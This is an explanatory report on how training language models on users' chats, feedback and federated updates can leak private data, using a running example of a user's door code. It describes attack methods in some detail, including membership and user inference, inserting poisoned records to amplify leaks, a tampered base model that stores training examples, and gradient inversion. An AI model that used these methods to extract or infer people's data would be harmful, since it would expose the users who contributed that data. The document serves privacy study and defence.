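A model may complete a passage correctly because it has memorized it or because the passage was easy to guess. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) measured how often a model completes a passage correctly by guessing. They took 5,000 Wikipedia passages from the training data of OLMo 2 32B, an open model, and 5,000 from entries written after its training data ended. They gave the model 50 tokens of each passage and checked how it continued.

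When only the next 10 tokens had to match, the model correctly completed 7.54 per cent of the passages it had trained on. It also completed 1.84 per cent of new passages, so about a quarter of the apparent extraction was good guessing rather than memorization. When 50 tokens had to match, the rates were 0.74 and 0.04 per cent, and the 0.04 per cent came from one passage whose text turned out to have been in the training data.

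Cooper and colleagues then proposed a stricter definition of extractable memorization. The model must give the passage a higher probability than comparable text it has never seen, and someone must be almost certain to obtain the passage within a realistic number of attempts. They tested this definition on *The Da Vinci Code* with Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, using a later book by the same author for comparison. The model had memorized 68.5 per cent of the novel by the first condition, but a person could extract only 12.3 per cent word for word within 100,000 attempts. The least probable passages that counted as memorized would have taken about 3 × 10²¹ attempts to extract.

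The first figure matters for privacy too. A burglar might have narrowed Mara's code down to five candidates, perhaps from the worn keys on the keypad. If he can see the probabilities the model gives to text, he can compare the five candidates without getting the model to output the code. Even a very small increase in the real code's probability from training might be enough to identify it.

A good model can often guess the end of an ordinary sentence, so reproducing ten tokens of Wikipedia is weak evidence that it memorised them. A random six-digit door code is also much shorter than 50 tokens, but the chance of guessing it is one in a million. The exposure score accounts for guessing by ranking the true secret against others of the same form.

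In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) found 1,000 passages that a model could complete, removed every exact copy from the training data and trained a new model, which still completed 74.4 per cent of them. Deleting the exact copies of a text may therefore do very little to stop a model from repeating it. Extraction still seems to be evidence that a text was in the training data, however, because such passages tend to be software licences and website boilerplate, which exist in many slightly different versions. Cooper and colleagues argue that near-copies should count as training data, and this seems right, since a model that has learned a licence from several versions has still memorized it.

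Tests for memorised personal data can also produce false matches. *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested three older multilingual models on email addresses and phone numbers in 32 languages. Given the 100 tokens that preceded each one in the training data, the largest model completed 1.08 per cent of the email addresses and 0.23 per cent of the phone numbers. But many of the prompts made the answer easy to guess. An email address often contains its owner's name, and a phone number may follow a fax number that differs by only a digit or two.

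Luo and colleagues measured the longest string that the prompt and the answer had in common. For email addresses that the model got right, this string covered 90 per cent of the answer on average, compared with 50 per cent for those it got wrong. When they kept only the cases with little overlap, the success rate fell almost to zero in every language. When the prompt contained only associated details, such as the person's name, the largest model recovered 0.06 per cent of email addresses and less than 0.01 per cent of phone numbers.

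They concluded that earlier studies had greatly overestimated leaks of personal data. This conclusion is convincing for email addresses that follow a pattern but weaker as a general claim, because their largest model had 13 billion weights and many real details probably appeared only a few times in its training data. Khaderi and colleagues used a similar precaution with Enron contacts, and about half or more of the apparent leaks remained. Canary experiments avoid the problem because nothing in the prompt hints at the random number, and they show strong memorization when the number appears often enough in the training data.

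### Copies, dilution and timing in pre-training

How many times a text must appear before a model memorizes it depends on how much other text is in the training data. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1 billion or 8 billion weights on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens. They inserted biographies, chats, book passages and test questions into some of the training sets, choosing at random which texts would appear and how often, from 0 to 256 times. They also trained matching models without the insertions. Because of the random selection, differences in memorization could not come from some texts being easier to memorize than others.

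The same number of copies had less effect in the larger training set, and the larger model memorized more from them than the smaller one did. When the training set had 100 billion tokens and 16 copies of a biography, someone who already knew most of the biography could get the 8-billion-parameter model to pick out a missing detail almost every time. Someone who knew only the person's name succeeded much less often.

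The inserted chats were written to fit invented personas, each under a random username. The models memorized the chats, but when Wei and colleagues gave them a username and ten possible personas, they did hardly better than guessing. They did somewhat better when given a persona and ten usernames. The best model then chose correctly 34 per cent of the time for chats that had appeared 64 times, compared with 10 per cent by chance. A model can therefore store what someone said and still be poor at using it to describe them. This would be some protection for a user whose chats only hint at an illness, but not for Mara, who typed the actual digits.

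Different wordings can make a fact easier to retrieve than exact copies. Wei and colleagues trained an 8-billion-weight model on paraphrases of the biographies and compared it with the model trained on identical copies. At least when there were many repetitions, the model trained on paraphrases was better at answering questions that supplied only a name. Users mention the same address, employer or illness in many chats, though they rarely paste the same message 16 times.

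Memorization also depended on when the inserted texts appeared in training. The final 1-billion-weight model had not memorized them when they appeared only in the first quarter, and it memorized more when they appeared only in the last quarter than when they were spread throughout. Wei and colleagues recommend putting sensitive data early in training. Chat companies usually do the opposite with users' conversations, which they mostly add during fine-tuning, after pre-training.

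Bordt and Pawelczyk looked more closely at small numbers of copies. They ran ten experiments in a single training run of a model with about 1.5 billion weights, trained on 210 billion tokens. For one experiment, they divided dialogues from a public dataset into 29 groups of 4,000. In most groups, each dialogue ended with a canary made of random, rare or unlikely tokens. The dialogues appeared 1, 4 or 16 times.

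Bordt and Pawelczyk used membership inference, which tests whether a given record was in the training data. Canaries made of rare tokens left the strongest trace, which was detectable to some extent even after one appearance. Going from 1 appearance to 16 doubled the measured risk. The other canaries showed a significant effect only at 16 appearances. Ordinary text without a canary, seen once, gave no signal in the standard test. Membership inference requires a copy of the dialogue, so a positive result does not mean that someone could extract the dialogue from the model.

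They also tracked how well the model predicted single batches of training text. It became much better at predicting a batch just after training on it, then gradually got worse until it did about as well as a model that had never seen the batch. Much of what a model learns from a text it sees once therefore seems to fade if training goes on for long enough.

### Fine-tuning on conversations

Fine-tuning uses far less data than pretraining, so each conversation has more influence. The model receives the user's message as input, but the training program usually calculates the error only on the assistant's reply. Schwarzschild and colleagues found that this greatly affects what the model memorizes.

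Researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B on 10,003 examples to classify questions from bank customers. Some examples contained an invented customer name and a four-digit reference code, which the model had to include in its reply. There are 10,000 such codes, so exposure can reach at most about 13.3 bits. When the code was visible in the customer's message, the median exposure stayed below 1.2 bits, close to chance, even after 64 appearances. When the message had a blank in place of the code, the median reached the maximum by 16 appearances.

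A model that can see the code in the message only has to copy it. When the researchers replaced the code with a different one, the model trained on visible codes copied the new one every time. A model trained with the code hidden could reduce its error only by storing which code belonged to which customer. In a separate experiment with screenshots, a code shown in binary gave results between those for visible and hidden codes when it appeared only a few times, because the model had to decode it rather than just copy it.

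This is mostly good news for Mara, because her code appears in both her message and the assistant's improved version of the note, so the model can learn to copy it rather than remember it. But if a privacy filter removed the digits from her message and missed them in the reply, the conversation would have the form that produced the strongest memorization in these experiments. An incomplete filter could therefore leave her worse off than no filter. She would also lose the protection if a company trained on users' messages as well as replies, since the model would have to predict the code where it first appeared.

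Other details of the training changed the results almost as much. With a constant step size, codes that appeared eight times near the start of fine-tuning had a median exposure of 3.68 bits, while those that appeared near the end reached the maximum. When the step size shrank during training, the order reversed, and the late codes scored only 1.32 bits.

Canaries also affected each other. In GPT-OSS-20B, codes that appeared four times had a median exposure of 3.36 bits when every code in the training set appeared four times. Their median exposure rose to the maximum when the set also included codes that appeared more often. Two pre-training studies, one by Wei and colleagues and one by Bordt and Pawelczyk, found hardly any such effects, perhaps because the inserted text made up less than 2 per cent of the data. Canaries can make up a much larger share of a fine-tuning set of 10,000 examples.

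Even one appearance in a set of that size can leave a measurable trace in the model. Schwarzschild and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an image-and-text model, to type codes that they had masked in screenshots. Codes that appeared once had a median exposure of 4.11 bits, or 6.99 when the set also contained frequently repeated codes. The higher figure puts the true code at about 160th place among 20,000. This is well short of extraction, but someone trying to guess the code would need far fewer attempts.

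Ustaomeroglu and colleagues found that models memorized more in fine-tuning when the dataset was small or the step size large. Memorization kept rising after the model reached its best performance on unseen examples, and levelled off only after about ten times as much training. Unlike in pre-training, larger models did not consistently memorize more when training stopped at the point of best performance. Stopping there removed much of the memorization but helped least with rare, unpredictable details in otherwise easy text, which would include a door code in a polite note about a cat.

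### Learning from feedback

As with Cursor Tab, most of what feedback can reveal is in the text the user reacted to. Pappu and colleagues followed such text through each stage of training from feedback. They worked mainly with Gemini Nano-1, a small Google model with 1.8 billion weights, which they trained to complete code. Their test data was 6,554 artificial Python programs, some of which contained file paths with the names of invented people, like the paths on many programmers' computers.

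After fine-tuning on examples, the company usually trains a reward model, a second model that predicts which answers people prefer. In the last stage, it uses the reward model to score the first model's answers and adjusts the first model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Pappu and colleagues found that most examples memorized during fine-tuning remained memorized after the last stage, but that the final model was unlikely to have memorized examples used only to train the reward model. The risk of memorizing examples used as prompts in the last stage was low and depended on the training settings.

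The likely reason is that very little of the original text reaches the final model through the reward model. The last stage discards the original completions and uses only the scores of the model's own answers. Some companies use a simpler method that skips the reward model and trains directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The model then trains on the text of the preferred answer, and Pappu and colleagues found more memorization with the direct method they tested. They repeated that comparison on models with 2 billion and 7 billion weights.

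The risk from a thumbs-up therefore depends on what the company does with it. If Mara approves the assistant's version of her note, her code will probably not reach the shared model if the company uses the note to train a reward model, but it could if the company adds the note to its fine-tuning examples. A coding tool that learns from accepted suggestions is probably closer to the reward model case, because it adjusts how likely its model is to repeat suggestions the model itself wrote. But a suggestion can include a password from the programmer's open file, and accepting it would reward the model for writing that password. As with Mara's note, the model might learn only to copy what it can see. Schwarzschild and colleagues say it is still an open question how reinforcement learning interacts with the effects of timing and repetition.

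### One log among millions

If each of the assistant's 1,000,000 users contributes 40 conversations, Mara's note is one of 40 million. A code that appeared once in Schwarzschild and colleagues' fine-tuning sets was in one of about 10,000 examples, so hers would be about 4,000 times as diluted. If the model trains on her note once and much more training follows, a stranger will almost certainly be unable to extract the code.

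Several ordinary things could change that. Mara may mention the code in other chats, or her neighbours may type in the same one. The company may train on the same pool several times. It may also finish by fine-tuning on a few thousand conversations, including Mara's, chosen for a special purpose such as improving replies about household tasks. In each case the number of users stays at a million, but the code appears more often in training, makes up a larger share of the data, or comes at a stage when the model is more likely to memorize it.

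A small risk for each user can also affect many users in total. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) cites earlier estimates that language models memorize between 0.1 and 10 per cent of their training sequences. If the lowest figure applied to 40 million conversations, the model would have memorized something from about 40,000 of them. The figure may well not apply, because web text contains many copies of the same passages and chat logs probably contain fewer.

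Differences in scale make the comparison harder. The largest Hubble model had 8 billion weights and was trained on 500 billion tokens, while Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion. A larger model memorizes more, but a larger training set makes each example less likely to be memorized. The small models alone are not enough to determine which effect would be stronger in a commercial assistant.

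An attacker may also know less than the testers did. Most extraction tests give the model the exact words that came before the passage. Anyone can look these up for a novel or a web page, but a stranger does not have Mara's note. People who know her could come closest. A former neighbour who kept last year's note has much of the wording and the old code, and might prompt the model with that text to get the new code.

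Random codes may not represent other private information well. Schwarzschild and colleagues warn that models may not memorize facts about a person the way they memorize digits. If a model learned from Mara's chats that Lena has multiple sclerosis, it could state this in many ways, and a test for an exact string would miss nearly all of them.

For most commercial models, only the company can answer these questions. Cooper and colleagues could compare passages from inside and outside OLMo 2's training data because its makers had published that data, but no company could publish its users' private chats. A company can plant canaries in its own pool, as Google did for Smart Compose. The OpenAI researchers planted canaries in public and artificial tasks and used models with public weights, so their results include no exposure score for a real pool of ChatGPT conversations.

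## How others can infer things about a user from the shared model

Training on a text usually makes a model at least slightly better at predicting it. In membership inference, someone who already has a text checks for that improvement to infer whether the model was trained on it. This can work even if the model would never output the text. In user inference, someone tests whether any of a person's data was used in training, and needs only other samples of that person's writing to do so.

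Both produce a yes or a no. For a general assistant, the answer may not matter much, since a yes would show that Mara had used the assistant and had not opted out. It would matter far more if an addiction clinic had fine-tuned an assistant on its patients' chats. *User Inference Attacks on Large Language Models* (Kandpal, Pillutla and colleagues, 2023) gives a similar example, a model fine-tuned only on people with a rare disease.

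### Testing a single record

The crudest test looks only at how well the model predicts the text. It makes many mistakes, because any model finds some texts easy. A polite email full of stock phrases gets a high probability whether or not it was in the pool. The attacker therefore compares the shared model with a reference model that has not trained on the text:

score = log(probability under the shared model) − log(probability under the reference model)

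Suppose the shared model gives Mara's note 20 times the probability that the reference model gives it. The note's score is the natural logarithm of 20, which is about 3. If similar notes from outside the pool rarely score above 2, the attacker will conclude that Mara's note was in the pool.

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues note that most tests of memorization make this comparison in some form, and that what counts as memorization depends on the reference. If the reference is a general language model, Mara's note may score highly just because the shared model has learned from other people how household notes are usually written. The ideal reference is the model from the definition of a leak, trained in the same way but without Mara's data. Only the company could train that model. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues approximated it by splitting their data in half and training a model on each half, so that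 anything both models learned cancelled out. An outsider has to use an open model or an earlier version of the shared one.

Researchers often sum up a test by its AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen member of the training data scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1.

### How many of the flagged records are members

A test's usefulness depends heavily on how many of the candidates were in the pool to begin with. Suppose an attacker tests 100,000 texts, of which 1 per cent were in the pool. The attack catches 10 per cent of members and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of non-members:

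members flagged = 1,000 × 10% = 100

non-members flagged = 99,000 × 0.1% = 99

Only about half of the 199 flagged texts were in the pool. A flag is therefore a poor basis for accusing anyone, though a flagged text is about 50 times more likely to be in the pool than one picked at random. If the attack wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the texts outside the pool instead, it would produce 990 false alarms, and only about 9 per cent of the flagged texts would be in the pool.

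In most experiments, half of the candidates are members. The original attack would then flag 5,000 members and 50 non-members, so 99 per cent of its flags would be correct. *Stop using Conventional Metrics to Evaluate Membership Inference Attacks on LLMs* (Baidoo and Diboo, 2026) objects to accuracy and AUC partly because an attack with a high AUC can still produce mostly false alarms when members are rare. Reporting how many members the attack catches at a fixed, low rate of false alarms is more informative.

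The figures in the example are realistic for a small fine-tuned model. Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski (2026), in *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models*, attacked versions of GPT-2 fine-tuned on three datasets. They identified 9.8 to 33.1 per cent of the training examples at a false alarm rate of 0.1 per cent.

An attack's average accuracy can also understate the danger to the people most at risk. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues cite a 2026 audit of medical imaging models in which the attack barely beat chance overall but was almost always right for some patients. A disproportionate number of those patients came from under-represented groups.

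### Whether the tests work on large language models

In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) found that these attacks mostly do not work. They ran five attacks on open models from the Pythia family with up to 12 billion weights, assuming that the attacker could see the probability the model gives to each token. No attack reached an AUC of 0.6 on any kind of text except computer code. On a mixture of all the training text, the best attack scored 0.558 against the largest model. Luo and colleagues later got similarly weak results from eight tests on text containing email addresses, in 25 languages.

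Duan and colleagues gave two main reasons. The models had trained on each text only about once, among a huge number of others, and unseen texts shared a lot of wording with the training data. For example, about a third of all seven-word sequences in unseen Wikipedia passages also appeared in the training data. When the researchers changed a few tokens in a training text, the attacks confidently classified it as unseen. If an attacker got a few words of Mara's note wrong, the attack might therefore classify the note as unseen, even if the model had stored the part that mattered.

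Earlier studies had reported much higher success, but many had compared members and non-members from different periods. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a popular benchmark that used Wikipedia articles from before 2017 as members and articles from after the start of 2023 as non-members. Other researchers showed that a simple program could tell the two groups apart by counting words, without access to any language model. It identified 94.7 per cent of members at a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, far better than the best attack on the same benchmark.

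Wang and colleagues avoided the problem by testing models partway through training. They counted the texts a model had already trained on as members and the texts still to come as non-members. The texts were in random order, so the two groups did not differ in any other way. Word counting did no better than chance on this split, and neither did any of six published attacks tested on Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion weights.

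An outsider could have enough resources to run those attacks. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) tested what a much better equipped attacker could do. They trained more than 4,000 models with between 10 million and 1 billion weights. For each attack, they used 128 reference models, each trained on a random half of the same collection of text. Any given text was in the training data of some reference models but not others, so they could measure how including it usually changed a model and look for the same change in the target model. A real attacker would need similar data, a great deal of computing power and knowledge of how the company trains its model.

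Even this attack had an AUC of only 0.547 to 0.699 when the models were trained on a typical amount of text for a single pass. In one experiment, half of all candidate texts were in the training data, compared with 713 of the 1,000 highest-scoring texts. If 1 per cent of candidates had been in the training data, about 2 in every 100 texts selected by the same scores would have been.

The attack worked better when models were trained on the same text more than once. When Hayes and colleagues halved the training set and trained one small model on it twice, the AUC rose from 0.620 to 0.744. Longer texts and those that came late in training tended to be easier to detect. But being able to detect a text did not mean that an attacker could easily extract it. Even the most extractable of the 713 members would have taken about 230,000 attempts to extract with 90 per cent confidence.

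Membership inference seems to be a modest risk for text used only once in pre-training. The risk to Mara may be greater, because her conversations would mostly enter in fine-tuning, where each one has more influence. Ilić and colleagues' attack needs token probabilities and a copy of the model from before fine-tuning. At a false alarm rate of 1 per cent, it identified 82.6 per cent of the news articles used to fine-tune GPT-2, but only 1.5 per cent when the fine-tuning used LoRA, which trains a small number of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. For the larger Llama 2 7B, it identified 99.0 per cent without LoRA and 17.6 per cent with it. The way a company fine-tunes its model may therefore matter more than the model's size.

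Hiding the probabilities may not stop an attacker. In *Pop Quiz Attack*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2026) turned each candidate text into multiple-choice questions and judged membership from the model's answers. They reported an average AUC of 0.873 across six models, including GPT-4o. As Wang and colleagues warned, a high score like this is good evidence only if the members and non-members are otherwise alike, which is hard for outsiders to establish with a closed model.

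Keeping users' text out of the model's direct training input does not necessarily help either. In one form of distillation, a student model writes its own answers, guided by a teacher model that can see the correct answer. *Leaky Students* (2026) shows that the student's fresh answers can still reveal which examples the teacher used, and that an attacker can detect this from text alone.

Feedback can leak in a similar way. Training on pairs of answers makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one, so someone who has both answers can check which one the model is now more likely to give. *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* (2026) compares the result with that of a model that never saw the user's choices. This comparison is essential because most people would prefer the better answer, so an attacker could often guess the user's choice without any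 leak.

### From a single record to a person

Few people besides Mara have the actual note. Kandpal and colleagues' attack works with other things she has written, such as emails to a former colleague. The attacker calculates the same score for each of m samples and takes the average:

average score = (1/m) × sum of log(probability under the shared model ÷ probability under the reference model)

If the average is above a chosen threshold, the attacker concludes that Mara's data was in the pool. This can work because people keep using the same greetings, mentioning the same places and making the same mistakes, so training on some of a person's text makes the model better at predicting the rest.

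Averaging helps the attacker because the score of a single text is noisy. Suppose including Mara's chats in the pool raises the score of her other writing by 0.1 on average, but scores vary from text to text with a standard deviation of 0.5. The attacker would learn almost nothing from one email. If the texts are independent, averaging 40 of them gives a score with a standard deviation of 0.5 ÷ √40, or about 0.08, which is smaller than the effect the attacker is looking for.

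The number of Mara's conversations in the pool also matters. Suppose she ends her requests with "ta ever so, M.", and the phrase appears in 40 of the other users' roughly 40 million conversations. If the company trains on one of her conversations, the total rises to 41, and a model that had learned the proportions perfectly would give the phrase 2.5 per cent more probability than it would have without her. If the company trains on all 40 of hers, the total rises to 80 and the probability doubles. This can happen even if none of her conversations contains a secret and the model hasn't memorized any of them.

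Kandpal and colleagues derived a general version of this for idealized models. The average score cannot exceed the user's share of the training data multiplied by a measure of how different the user's writing is from everyone else's. Going from 1 conversation to 40 makes this limit about 40 times higher. This also explains why a user with a tiny share of a large pool can still stand out by writing something that almost nobody else writes.

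Their experiments fitted this pattern. They fine-tuned a model with 125 million weights on each of three datasets and tested it with held-back samples. The AUC was 0.88 for emails from 136 people at Enron, 0.66 for articles from 2,839 news sites (each treated as a user), and 0.56 for comments from 5,194 Reddit users. The Enron senders each supplied a larger share of the data, and their emails contained names and signatures. Even one email per person gave an AUC of 0.73. In the test on news articles, a model ten times larger was no more exposed.

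Kandpal and colleagues also created artificial users by inserting the same short phrase into all of a real user's texts. A ten-token phrase raised the AUC for Reddit from 0.56 to 0.65. For news articles, the AUC for such users was 0.77 when each contributed 100 documents and almost at chance when each contributed five.

Capping each user's contribution therefore looks like a good defence for a company with many users. Other common measures helped less. Removing duplicate news articles lowered the attack's AUC from 0.657 to 0.591. Stopping training early did not help much either, because the attack on the news model reached 95 per cent of its final AUC after 5 per cent of the fine-tuning.

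Mara is one of a million users, so her share of the pool is far smaller than that of anyone in these experiments, and an attack based on her general style would probably fail. The risk is greater for someone who uses the assistant all day, writes in an unusual way or has their data included in a small fine-tuning set.

### Faces, handwriting and robot movements

Some products share only part of a model between users. The shared part turns a photo or a text into a list of numbers, called a representation. A small personal part then uses those numbers for one user's tasks, such as tagging the people in their photos. The shared part is supposed to learn only general patterns, so it might seem safe to release.

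Abascal, Berrios and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box Privacy Attacks on Shared Representations in Multitask Learning*, tested this by feeding several samples from one person into the shared part and measuring how similar the resulting lists of numbers were. If the person's data had been used in training, the lists tended to be related in a recognizable way. The attack needs no reference model, and no access to the individual updates that devices send in federated learning. The best AUC in each setting was:

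| Data | Attacker has samples used in training | Attacker has only fresh samples |
|---|---|---|
| Photos of celebrities | 0.917 | 0.552 |
| Handwriting | 0.691 | 0.574 |
| Posts on Stack Overflow, a programming forum | 1.000 | 0.624 |

The attack worked much better with the actual training samples, especially for photos. With fresh samples, which had not been used in training, it beat chance only slightly for faces and handwriting. It was much stronger when the researchers gave each topic, rather than each person, its own part of the model. It could then use fresh posts to detect whether a topic had been in the training data, with an AUC of 0.935. This reveals something about a group, and would expose one user only if that user had supplied most of the posts on the topic.

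Abascal and colleagues explained the gap with a simpler case, in which a company releases only the average of many people's data. Each of T people contributes N records, and each record consists of d measurements. An attacker with fresh samples can expect a signal of

(d ÷ T) × variation between people

and one with training samples gets an additional

(d ÷ T) × variation within one person's records ÷ N

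Richer records expose people more, and adding contributors reduces each person's exposure. In a simulation, increasing the number of contributors from 64 to 512 lowered the AUC for fresh samples from 0.871 to 0.656.

Robots appear to be more exposed, at least when their training sets are small. In *Membership Inference Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) studied models that take in a camera image and an instruction and produce a movement. They fine-tuned the models on half of a set of recorded demonstrations (the members) and held out the other half (the non-members). They gave OpenVLA, one of these models, the image and instruction from one moment of a recording and compared its movement with the recorded one. Without access to the model's probabilities, this test had an average AUC of 0.92 and identified about 70 per cent of members while wrongly flagging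 1 per cent of non-members.

A whole recording gave the attacker even more information. The robot moved more smoothly through demonstrations it had trained on, and smoothness alone identified them with an AUC of 0.999. The attacker needs the images and the instruction for this, but not the recorded movements. Peng and colleagues suggest that the models are so exposed because developers often train them repeatedly on small datasets, and because a movement has far fewer possible values than a sentence. Someone with video of a household robot's chores might be able to find out whether a company had trained a model on those chores.

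These figures probably overstate the risk for a fleet of cars, which can supply far more recordings than there were demonstrations in these tests. But a large total does not protect a person who supplied nearly all the relevant data, as Tomas did for the bend near his house.

### Attackers who contribute to the pool

So far the attacker has only queried the model. In fleet learning, he can usually also open an account and add to its training data. Florian Tramèr and colleagues showed in *Truth Serum* (2022) that an attacker who does this can make a model leak more about other people's data.

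The attack works by making another user's ordinary record look like an exception. Mara's note says "please feed the cat twice a day". The last word is easy to guess, so an attacker would normally learn almost nothing from seeing the model predict it. Suppose he submits hundreds of conversations in which the same words are followed by "fortnight" instead. A model trained on his conversations but not on Mara's note will strongly favour "fortnight". Including her note in the training data makes the model give "day" a higher probability than it otherwise would, and the attacker can check for that difference.

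The same idea works for models that sort records into categories. The attacker adds copies of a target record with the wrong label. If the correctly labelled original is missing from the training data, the model gives the wrong label with high confidence. If the original is present, the model has to fit it as a special case to label it correctly, and its confidence in the wrong label drops.

This still counts as a leak from Mara when the two models are compared, because the attacker's conversations are in both pools and only Mara's are missing from the second. The company also cannot measure her risk once and rely on the result, because the risk depends on what other people submit later.

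The attacker needs to know roughly what Mara wrote, and the company trains on only a small subset of conversations, so most of his may never be used for training. He could improve his chances by opening many accounts or, with some products, by pressing the thumbs-up button. Removing near-duplicates and limiting each account's contribution would make the attack harder. A filter for personal information might not catch it, since his conversations need not contain any.

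An attacker can also tamper with the model before the company trains it, since many companies start from a base model that someone else has published. In 2024 Shanglun Feng and Tramèr described how the publisher could alter some of the model's weights so that they store individual training examples. For a simple unit in a network, the gradient is proportional to the unit's input, so a single update can write a copy of that input into the weights. The altered unit then switches off, so later training doesn't overwrite the copy. An attacker who can inspect the fine-tuned weights can recover the input. A company that fine-tunes a downloaded base model on users' chats is therefore trusting the publisher with those chats, even if it never shares them.

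### Comparing one release with the next

A fleet model's earlier release can be an excellent reference model. The two releases usually have much the same design and general knowledge, so most of what they share cancels out when an attacker compares them. The remaining differences come largely from the data added in between. *Analyzing Information Leakage of Updates to Natural Language Models* (Zanella-Béguelin et al., 2020) studied this and also showed that an attacker does not need a candidate text. He can build one token by token, following the continuations whose probability has risen most since the previous release.

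If the company adds Mara's conversations to the training data between two releases, her door code might be one of the codes that rose most in the model's list of likely codes but still be far down that list. The attacker would miss it by looking only at the latest model.

Ilić and colleagues' attack similarly compares a fine-tuned model with its version from before fine-tuning. It uses only the positions where the fine-tuned model's first choice for the next token is wrong, because where that choice is right, both versions usually give the correct token a high probability and so differ little. Across the wrongly predicted positions, the attack adds up the increases in the correct tokens' log-probabilities and divides the sum by the total of the decreases. Text from the training data tends to have a high ratio, because training raised the probabilities of the correct tokens even where they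 did not become the model's first choice.

Frequent updates make the comparison more precise. If a company trains on 40 million conversations and releases a model every 90 days, each comparison covers all 40 million. If it updates every five hours, as Cursor has done with its coding agent, the same conversations are split across 432 updates. Spread evenly, that is about 93,000 per update, so Mara's note would be one of 93,000 rather than one of 40 million. The date of the update would also show roughly when she wrote the note, which could matter because it was about an empty flat. If texts that come late in training are easier to detect, frequent updates would also make each text easier to detect, because the model is released soon after training on it.

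The danger may be smaller in practice. A short update changes the weights less, so there may be little for an attacker to find. Companies often change other things at the same time, such as the training settings or the mix of data, which adds noise. Learning from users' reactions, as Cursor's agent does, probably also leaves a weaker trace than training on their text. The attacker also needs access to the model from both before and after the update, preferably with token probabilities. A company can withdraw the old model, but people can keep any answers they have saved from it and any published weights they have downloaded.

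Comparing two versions of a model can also expose data that has been removed. Suppose Mara asks the company to delete her data and the company, unlike most, retrains the model without her conversations. The new model, taken alone, is safer for her. But anyone who kept the old model can look for text that the new one finds less probable, so her request can help them work out what was deleted.

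## What model updates reveal in federated learning

In federated learning, the attacker can study the changes that each device sends to the server during training, as well as the finished model. If Mara types the note to her neighbour on a keyboard that learns this way, her privacy depends on how much of the note someone can work out from those changes.

### Federated averaging

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, proposed the method at Google for data on phones that is too private or too bulky to collect in one place. Their algorithm, federated averaging, works in rounds:

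1. The server sends the current weights to a selection of devices.
2. Each device trains the model on its own data.
3. Each device sends back a model update, which is the difference between its new weights and the ones it received.
4. The server averages the updates, adds the average to the weights and starts the next round.

If three phones send changes of +0.3, −0.1 and +0.1 for some weight, the server raises that weight by their average, 0.1. Devices with more data usually count for more. In the simplest version, each device takes a single training step and in effect sends its gradient. McMahan and colleagues let devices take many steps before reporting, which cut the number of rounds by a factor of 10 to 100.

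Federated learning lets a company train on what people type without holding the text. This privacy claim is correct about where the text is stored, but it doesn't cover what the model updates contain.

### Why an update can contain the data

A basic layer of a neural network takes a list of numbers, x, and computes

z = Wx + b

where W is a table of weights and b is a list of extra weights called biases. Each row of W, with its bias, forms one unit of the layer. For a unit with two inputs,

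z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b

If b rises by a tiny amount, z rises by the same amount. If w₁ rises by that amount, z rises by x₁ times as much. So the gradient for w₁ is always x₁ times the gradient for b, and the gradient for w₂ is x₂ times the gradient for b.

Suppose the input on Mara's phone is x = (3, 1) and the gradient for b is 0.2. The gradients for the two weights are then

0.2 × (3, 1) = (0.6, 0.2)

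Anyone who sees the update can divide them by the gradient for b:

(0.6 ÷ 0.2, 0.2 ÷ 0.2) = (3, 1)

This recovers Mara's input exactly, with no guessing and very little computation. The training step also multiplies every gradient by the step size, but the step size cancels in the division.

Now suppose the server sees only the average of Mara's update and another user's. His input is (1, 5) and his gradient for b is 0.6, so his weight gradients are (0.6, 3). The averages are (0.6, 1.6) for the weights and 0.4 for b, and dividing gives

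(0.6 ÷ 0.4, 1.6 ÷ 0.4) = (1.5, 4)

That input is a weighted average of the two users' inputs and matches neither. The other user's input counts three times as much as Mara's because his gradient for b was three times as large. Training on several of Mara's own sentences at once mixes them in the same way.

This protection can fail. Many networks use units that switch off for some inputs, and a unit that is off has a gradient of zero. If the other user's input leaves this unit off, the averages are (0.3, 0.1) and 0.1, and the division gives (3, 1) again. A layer also has hundreds or thousands of units, each of which mixes the same inputs in different proportions. An attacker who can list the possible inputs, such as the words in a vocabulary, can check which of them fit all the mixtures.

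### What a server can reconstruct by watching

In the simplest attack, the server follows the rules but stores and analyses each device's update. A rogue employee or an intruder with access to the server could do the same.

Zhu, Liu and Han (2019), in *Deep Leakage from Gradients*, showed that an observer who sees the gradient from a device could reconstruct inputs to ordinary networks with many layers. The attacker starts with random noise, computes the gradient it would produce, and repeatedly makes small changes to the noise to bring that gradient closer to the device's. Zhu and colleagues recovered images accurate to the pixel and text that matched token for token. Geiping, Bauermeister and colleagues (2020), in *Inverting Gradients*, compared only the direction of the gradients. They reconstructed high-resolution images from trained deep networks and concluded that averaging over several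 images or training steps did not protect users.

Text was at first harder to recover than images, because an attacker can adjust a pixel slightly but not a word. *DAGER* (Petrov, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2024) takes advantage of text having a limited set of possible tokens, so an attacker can test each one. A language model converts each token into a fixed list of numbers, which anyone with the model can look up. The gradient of an early layer consists of mixtures of the lists for the tokens in the batch. If the batch has fewer tokens than each list has numbers, the list for a token outside the batch can almost never be made by combining those mixtures. *DAGER* therefore tests every token in the vocabulary at every position, keeps those that pass, and uses the next layer to work out their order. In one batch of 32 sentences, the first test cut about 50,000 possible opening tokens to fewer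 than 300, and the test on the next layer left exactly the 32 correct ones.

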